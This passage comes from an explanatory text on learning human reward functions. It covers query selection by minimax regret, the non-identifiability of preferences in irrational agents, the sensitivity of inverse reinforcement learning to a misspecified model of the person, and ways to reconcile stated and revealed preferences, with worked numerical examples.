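The question about C also works fairly well when people make mistakes. Suppose the person follows the Bradley–Terry model with λ = 0.1 and the agent delivers whatever they choose. If y is 0.6, they wrongly choose C about 18 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 0.027. Mistakes become more common as y gets closer to 0.75, but each one loses less, so the average loss is never more than about 0.028 for any y.

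### How many questions it takes

Regan and Boutilier tested questions of the form "is the reward for this action in this state at least b?" Few people could answer that directly, so the researchers turned it into a choice between the action and a gamble over the best and worst possibilities, like the choice between B and a gamble.

Their simpler method queries the reward with the widest remaining interval, and the answer halves that interval. The regret-driven method starts from the current minimax-regret policy and the rival policy that would beat it by the most in the worst case. It multiplies the width of each reward's interval by how often either policy would collect that reward, then queries the reward with the largest product. A reward that neither policy collects can't affect the difference in value between them, however uncertain it is.

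With 50 unknown rewards, the regret-driven method brought the largest regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions. At that point, 67.8 per cent of the total width of the intervals remained, compared with 15.6 per cent for the method that halves the widest interval. An agent can therefore find the best policy while still uncertain about most of the reward function. In a larger problem with 900 state–action pairs, regret was close to zero after 200 questions, fewer than one for every four unknown rewards.

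The volume of the set could not have guided the choice of questions in these experiments. When each reward has its own interval, the set is a box, and a question about the midpoint of any interval halves the box's volume. By that measure, all midpoint questions are equally good, including those about rewards that do not affect the decision.

*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003) considers all possible gambles of this kind and shows that a computer can find the best next question in polynomial time, under several definitions of "best". One definition did considerably better than the others in tests. All the definitions look only one question ahead, which can be a mistake. Suppose an agent can deliver something worth exactly 0.5, or one of two new outcomes, F and G, each worth anything from 0 to 1. The sure option has a largest regret of 0.5. Comparing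 any two of the three options can still leave a largest regret of 0.5, so an agent that looks one question ahead might see no point in asking for a comparison. But asking which of F and G is better, and then whether the winner is better than the sure option, always identifies the best option.

Assuming a simpler form for the reward also reduces the number of questions. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) studies rewards that are sums of separate parts. If a situation has five features with four possible values each, there are 1,024 combinations but only 20 parts to ask about. This saving depends on the features not interacting. Rain and car ownership, for example, would interact if rain mattered only to someone without a car.

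Active inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to demonstrations and exploration by letting the learner choose where to gather data. Metelli and colleagues describe AceIRL, an algorithm that David Lindner, Andreas Krause and Giorgia Ramponi published in 2022. It measures the error in its estimates by how much value a policy trained on a recovered reward would lose, which is closer to regret than to volume. In the worst case, the data it needs grows with H⁵SA/ε². We can infer little from this guarantee about how many demonstrations a careful choice would save in an ordinary problem. The guarantee also can't be compared directly with the one for equal sampling, because AceIRL can't move directly to an arbitrary state and has an easier target than the whole identified set.

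### When to ask and when to act

An agent has no reason to ask another question if the same action is best under every reward function left in the set. It should also act without asking if the largest possible regret is small enough to accept, which is when Regan and Boutilier stop asking questions. Otherwise it should ask, provided that some question, or short series of questions, would reduce the regret by more than the trouble it causes the person.

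How much an agent should give up to ask a question depends on its decision rule. An agent that uses minimax regret and must pick one option would give up as much as 0.15 to ask about C and the 0.75 gamble, because the answer removes a possible loss of that size. If it can choose at random between the options, it would give up at most 0.094. An agent that averages evenly over the triangle expects to lose only 0.007 by delivering C without asking. If the question annoys the person by 0.02 on the same scale, the minimax-regret agent should ask and the averaging agent should deliver C without asking.

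This changes if the same choice comes up many times. Over a hundred occasions, the averaging agent expects to lose a total of 0.7 by always delivering C, so it too should ask before the first delivery.

Some questions are not worth asking because their answers can't narrow down the person's reward function. For example, asking a gym-goer whether they will join next month can't distinguish between the two gym rewards, because both predict the same behaviour. An agent deciding whether to make that person a member for life should ask them to compare membership with staying out. If it can't ask that, it has no reason to delay the decision to collect more records of joining and quitting.

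## When the assumed model of the person is wrong

Asking good questions helps an agent only if it interprets the answers correctly. Every guarantee so far assumes that the true reward function is in the identified set. That assumption may be false if the model of behaviour is wrong, a problem known as misspecification.

In the four-outcome example, the person chose B over a gamble with a 0.6 chance of A, then said that C was better than B. If they maximise expected value, then y ≥ x ≥ 0.6, so delivering C instead of a gamble worth 0.75 loses at most 0.15. But suppose they dislike risk and value every gamble at 0.15 below its expected value, and the true values are x = 0.5 and y = 0.55. They then chose B because they treated the first gamble as worth 0.45 instead of 0.6. Delivering C now loses 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20, which is more than the calculated maximum of 0.15.

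That calculation assumes the markdown is a mistake. The person would make the same choices if uncertainty really did make them worse off, but then the second gamble would be worth only 0.60 to them, and delivering C would lose 0.05.

### Mistakes and preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity is general. In their terms, a planner p is whatever turns a person's reward function R into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. The researcher sees the person's policy π but doesn't know the planner, and looks for pairs (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

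Without assumptions about the planner, the identified set contains every reward function, because one possible planner produces the person's policy π whatever the reward is. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because the planner's output might not depend on the reward there either.

A machine in this position can't guarantee low regret by choosing cautiously. Suppose it follows a policy with expected return J under a reward function R, where the best possible return is J_max and the worst is J_min. Its regret is J_max − J under R and J − J_min under −R. These add up to J_max − J_min, so at least one of them is half of that gap or more. For the R with the widest gap, the gap equals the largest possible regret, so every policy has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from earlier work by Tom Everitt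 and colleagues.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they describe three pairs that always fit:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner just follows π.
- The reward is 1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner maximises the immediate reward.
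- The reward is −1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner minimises the immediate reward.

Each of these absurd explanations takes little more code than π itself. No pair of planner and reward function that fits can be much shorter than π, because running the planner on the reward function produces π, so these explanations are among the simplest. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also hardly changes the length of the program. The explanation that someone likes B and chooses well is therefore about as simple as the explanation that they hate B and choose badly.

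Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than these. It would have to include the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and explain why the number has less effect on what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and sometimes change their minds. Their arguments are informal, and they present the claim as a conjecture.

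The conjecture is the weakest part of their case. If people really have aims and pursue them imperfectly, a reasonable explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the person's behaviour. The argument may also prove too much. We could "explain" the history of the universe by putting all of it into the initial conditions and adding laws that do nothing, but few people conclude that simplicity is no guide in physics.

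This reply doesn't deal with the reversed signs. Such ties are harmless in physics because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, we can use either theory to make predictions. But it matters a great deal whether a machine maximises R or −R.

A mild assumption is enough to rule out −R, for example that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, because behaviour alone can't establish them. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since we often agree about one another's mistakes. The practical questions are therefore which assumptions to make and how much a conclusion depends on them.

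Learning the planner from data has had mixed results. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports that using a learned planner can estimate the reward better than assuming a wrong one. But the planner had to be approximate to be learnable, and the loss from using an approximate planner instead of an exact one was much larger than the gain from learning. The paper recommends a middle ground that uses what we already know about human biases.

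### Which errors matter

Skalse (2025) remarks in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete model of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. Researchers will have to work with models that are at best mostly right, so they need to know which errors they can tolerate.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give a formal criterion. Let f be the model that the researcher assumes and g the true one. The researcher observes g(R*) and finds a reward function R with f(R) = g(R*). Let d(R₁, R₂) be a distance between reward functions that is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Then f is ε-robust to misspecification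 with g if four conditions hold:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε. The learned reward function is therefore close to the true one.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε, so the method also works when the model is right.
3. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too.
4. f and g are different.

For the two models of random error, any two reward functions that produce the same policy are at distance zero. Skalse and Abate prove that such a model, f, is ε-robust to a person whose actual behaviour is g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)), where t is a transformation that never moves a reward function by more than ε. An error is therefore tolerable if the person always behaves as the model predicts for somebody with nearly the same reward function.

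A wrong value for the noise level λ passes this test with ε = 0, because doubling λ doubles the inferred rewards without changing how they rank policies. In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong λ is the only error either model can contain if the learned reward must rank every policy correctly.

The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much more misspecification if only the optimal policies have to be right. The person then only has to take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If a driver picks the better of two roads 60 per cent of the time, however much better it is, the model will infer a difference of 0.41λ between the roads. That difference may be the wrong size, but the model will still identify the better road. By the same standard, a model that assumes the person never errs tolerates no misspecification.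 Our risk-averse person fails even the Boltzmann-rational model's looser condition, because they usually choose B when the gamble is worth more.

Even a very small error in the assumed model can fail the test. Suppose an option brings a reward of a now and b one step later, and the alternative is worth 0. The person's discount factor is 0.9 and the option is worth 1 to them, so a + 0.9b = 1. A researcher who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 will look for rewards that satisfy a + 0.89b = 1. One solution is a = 179 and b = −200. With the person's real discount factor, those rewards make the option worth 179 − 180 = −1, so a reward function that fits perfectly under the researcher's assumption gives the option's value the wrong sign. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any model that shaping leaves unchanged, no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee ε below 0.5, unless actions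 have no effect on what happens next.

They prove the same for errors in the transition probabilities when successor-state redistribution leaves the model unchanged. For example, a robot told to go right on a slippery floor moves straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each with probability 1/3. One reward function gives 1 for all three results, and another gives −1 for moving straight and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1. With the signs reversed for moving left, both average −1 there, so a person with either reward function steers the robot the same way. On a floor that isn't slippery, the first favours moving right and the second favours moving left, and the distance between them is 1. A researcher who wrongly assumes the floor isn't slippery will therefore infer a reward function that is at least 0.5 away from one of them, and can't know which.

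These theorems describe the worst case, and the damage is often smaller. A machine that plans with the same false discount factor of 0.89 will value the option at 1 and choose correctly. The two errors cancel while the environment stays the same, unless somebody later corrects the discount factor. The example also needed very large rewards. If a and b must be between −1 and 1, the same error in the discount factor changes the option's value by at most 0.01. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards can avoid some of their negative results if the true reward function satisfies the restriction.

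Another of their theorems covers small errors in the observed policy. If someone turns left 50.1 per cent of the time, the standard models imply a slight preference for left, and at 49.9 per cent a slight preference for right. The two inferred reward functions are at distance 1, although the policies are almost the same. This is less serious than it sounds because the distance ignores the strength of the preference, and here the preferred turn is better by only 0.004λ.

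A more realistic model can reduce misspecification but leave more of the reward function unidentified. Psychologists find that many people discount hyperbolically, so a short delay matters much more to them when it starts now than when it starts in a year. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of such people generally isn't enough to identify the right optimal policy, even if the researcher's model is correct.

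### When no reward function fits

A false model is easiest to detect when the person does something that should be impossible under it. Suppose the person who preferred B to the first gamble, and C to B, also gives up C for a gamble with a 0.5 chance of A. If they maximise expected value, then

x ≥ 0.6, y ≥ x and y ≤ 0.5.

No reward function satisfies all three. If we trust the last two, we have to loosen the first by at least 0.1, to x ≥ 0.5, which leaves only x = y = 0.5. We could also loosen the others. If we loosen the three constraints by s₁, s₂ and s₃, some reward function fits exactly when

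s₁ + s₂ + s₃ ≥ 0.1.

The contradiction therefore shows how large the errors must be in total, but not which answer is wrong, and the agent may not need to know. Since y ≤ 0.5 + s₃, C can be better than the gamble worth 0.75 only if the third constraint is wrong by more than 0.25. The agent should deliver the gamble unless it suspects an error that large.

The contradiction also rules out a steady dislike of risk as an explanation. If the person values every gamble less by the same amount h, their answers imply x ≥ 0.6 − h and y ≤ 0.5 − h, which still contradict y ≥ x. The person may have misspoken, changed their mind between questions, or meant something else by "better".

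If people sometimes choose at random, a single contradiction is weak evidence that the assumed model is wrong, so the researcher should repeat the questions. Sampling error can also make estimated constraints conflict when the true ones don't.

The identified set can be non-empty even when the model is wrong. With only the first two answers, the set was a triangle of reasonable size that excluded the true values, x = 0.5 and y = 0.55. A person who marks gambles down by 0.15 is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 0.65 chance of A, and between C and one with a 0.70 chance. Every choice they make between a sure outcome and a gamble on A or D fits x = 0.65 and y = 0.70, so asking more of these questions could narrow the set to that wrong point without producing a contradiction.

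The researcher could expose the error with a different kind of question, a choice between a 0.5 chance of B and a 0.3 chance of A, with D as the other outcome in both gambles. If x were 0.65, the first gamble would be worth 0.325 and the second 0.3, so the person should take the first. The first is actually worth 0.25, and because the person marks both gambles down equally, they take the second. That choice implies x ≤ 0.6, which contradicts 0.65. To test for a suspected error, the researcher therefore needs a question where the error changes the model's predictions but not the person's choice, or the reverse.

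For some models of the person, behaviour from a single environment can't reveal that the model is wrong. Under the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits some reward function. Testing these models requires restrictions on the rewards or data from outside that environment. Even then, the tests can't separate mistakes from preferences, because the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe fit any behaviour.

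A false model can also make the result look unusually precise. If the third answer had implied y ≤ 0.6 instead of y ≤ 0.5, the only reward function left would have been x = y = 0.6. This would have looked like point identification, even though a slightly stronger third answer would have left no reward function at all. When constraints from different sources leave a very small set of reward functions, a researcher should check whether the sources almost contradict each other.

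### How wrong the model can be before the decision changes

A researcher can loosen the constraints from the start instead of waiting for a contradiction. The declared limits on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best already do this for demonstrations. In the example with four outcomes, without the contradictory third answer, the researcher can loosen x ≥ 0.6 to x ≥ 0.6 − s. The value of C is then between 0.6 − s and 1. The largest regret of delivering C is 0.15 + s, and the largest regret of the gamble worth 0.75 is still 0.25.

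If the agent must pick one option by minimax regret, it switches from C to the gamble once s is above 0.1. That value is the decision's breakdown point, the largest loosening at which the agent still chooses C. The true x in the opening example was 0.5, which the set includes only if s is at least 0.1. A researcher who thought such an error plausible would have known that the case for C was fragile.

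| Conclusion | Breakdown point |
|---|---|
| C is better than a gamble with a 0.5 chance of A | 0.1 |
| Minimax regret favours C over the gamble worth 0.75 | 0.1 |
| The average over the triangle favours C over the gamble worth 0.75 | 0.35 |

The decision based on averaging stays the same under more loosening partly because uniform weights make low values of y less likely than high ones. Its larger breakdown point is not evidence that those weights are right. An agent that can choose at random shifts gradually, delivering C with probability 0.25/(0.40 + s), which falls from 0.625 to 0.5 as s rises from 0 to 0.1.

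With a breakdown point, a researcher can ask whether the model is wrong by more than a given amount, instead of whether it is true. The researcher must still judge how large an error is plausible, but does not have to defend one exact model.

Christensen and Connault's bounds suit this kind of analysis because they are calculated without fixing the distribution of the private shocks. The assumed distribution affects both the researcher's estimates of the payoffs and their predictions of behaviour under a new policy. A common shortcut is to measure how fast the prediction changes for very small departures from the assumed distribution and extrapolate to larger ones. Christensen and Connault warn that this can mislead when the model is nonlinear, and in their dynamic discrete choice example, the full calculation reveals asymmetries that the shortcut could miss. Their method allows errors only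 in the distribution of the shocks, so it does not cover the case where people are not maximising anything.

Another approach is to keep a set of models alongside the set of reward functions. Suppose the person marks gambles down by an unknown amount h, between 0 and 0.15. Choosing B then implies x ≥ 0.6 − h. This resembles loosening the constraint, but the researcher can learn h because the same h affects every answer about a gamble. If the person is indifferent between a 0.5 chance of B and a 0.25 chance of A, h cancels and x = 0.5. If they are also indifferent between B and a 0.65 chance of A, then h = 0.15.

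The agent can't learn from any such question whether the markdown is a mistake, and the decision can depend on that. Suppose the agent has only the first two answers and knows that h is between 0 and 0.15.

| What the markdown is | Largest regret of C | Largest regret of the gamble worth 0.75 before any markdown | Choice under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake | 0.30 | 0.25 | The gamble |
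| A real preference | 0.15 | 0.40 | C |

If the markdown is a real preference, it lowers the value of both the gamble the person refused and the one the agent might deliver. The designer has to decide how to treat the markdown, or ask the person whether they would want to correct it.

People can also act on false beliefs about the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers a set of world models an agent might have, each covering both the reward and how other parts of the environment affect one another. It then examines which actions the agent might take in a new situation under any of these models. This avoids assuming that the agent understands its environment correctly, but leaves more explanations to consider.

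### When people say one thing and do another

Behaviour and stated choices can conflict because a researcher has misread one of them. The person may have judged decisions when the researcher thought they were judging outcomes, or may have seen only part of what happened. A better model of how the person answers can resolve these conflicts. Other conflicts remain because behaviour and stated choices measure different things.

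*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have mentioned the toast only to impress friends, or she may sincerely want to eat healthily but give in to temptation.

Alice's choices can be better evidence of what she wants than her statements, because choosing cake means giving up toast and saying she prefers cake does not. Her past orders are also probably the best guide to what she will order tomorrow. But she may regret a choice made from habit or in a weak moment, and a machine that learns only from such choices will keep offering her cake when she is trying to stop eating it. Her statements can express aims that she has thought about but not yet managed to act on, and can cover options she has never had. It is also possible that no single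 reward function describes Alice, who may want cake at the counter and toast when planning the week.

These views are partly answers to different questions. A café deciding how much cake to bake should look at what people buy. If Alice has asked an assistant for help with eating better, the assistant has good reason to give more weight to the stated aim, because that is what the help is for. If nobody has said which aim should guide the machine, more records of what Alice eats will not settle the question.

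Combining the two sources as though both models were right can favour an answer that neither source supports. Suppose Alice's best meal is toast, cake or pasta, and each starts with the same weight. Alice's statement has a probability of 0.9 if toast is best, 0.001 if cake is and 0.05 if pasta is. For Alice's behaviour, the corresponding probabilities are 0.001, 0.9 and 0.05. Multiplying the two probabilities for each meal gives pasta 58 per cent of the total weight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that when models conflict, every reward function fits at least one source badly, and the combined probabilities are likely to be worthless.

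If we think one source is right but don't know which, we should take the union of the two identified sets instead of their intersection. In the four-outcome example, suppose what the person said implies y ≥ x ≥ 0.6, but what they did implies y ≤ 0.5. Under the union, y could be anything from 0 to 0.5 or from 0.6 to 1. The largest regret is 0.75 for delivering C and 0.25 for delivering the gamble worth 0.75, so an agent that must choose between them by minimax regret delivers the gamble. Its regret is then at most 0.25 if either source is right.

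The person's true reward function may also lie between those inferred from the different sources. In another example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, an assistant is booking a flight for Alice, who asks for the shortest one but has usually bought cheap ones.

| Flight | Price | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 9 hours |
| 2 | $2 | 5 hours |
| 3 | $6 | 2 hours |
| 4 | $9 | 1 hour |

The first flight is best if a dollar matters nine times as much as an hour, the second if they matter equally, the third if an hour matters twice as much as a dollar, and the fourth if an hour matters nine times as much. The assistant should therefore keep all four possibilities open and ask before booking.

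Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method that starts with one reward function from each source. It simulates behaviour that follows the first function some of the time and the second the rest of the time, then finds a single reward function that explains the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of reward functions. They prove that acting on any of these is at least as good, under the true reward function, as acting on the worse of the two originals. This guarantee is reassuring if both originals are acceptable, but weak if both are bad.

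The right width for the range depends on how badly the sources might be wrong. In a simulated kitchen, a machine can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. One source gives cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, the other gives toast 3 and cake 0, and both give pasta 1. The proposed method covers only behaviour between the two sources, so the machine should make dough, which is useful for both cake and toast. A wider version lets each food's weight come from either source, which allows for the possibility that cake and toast are both worth 0 and only pasta has value. The machine should then leave the flour alone until it has more information.
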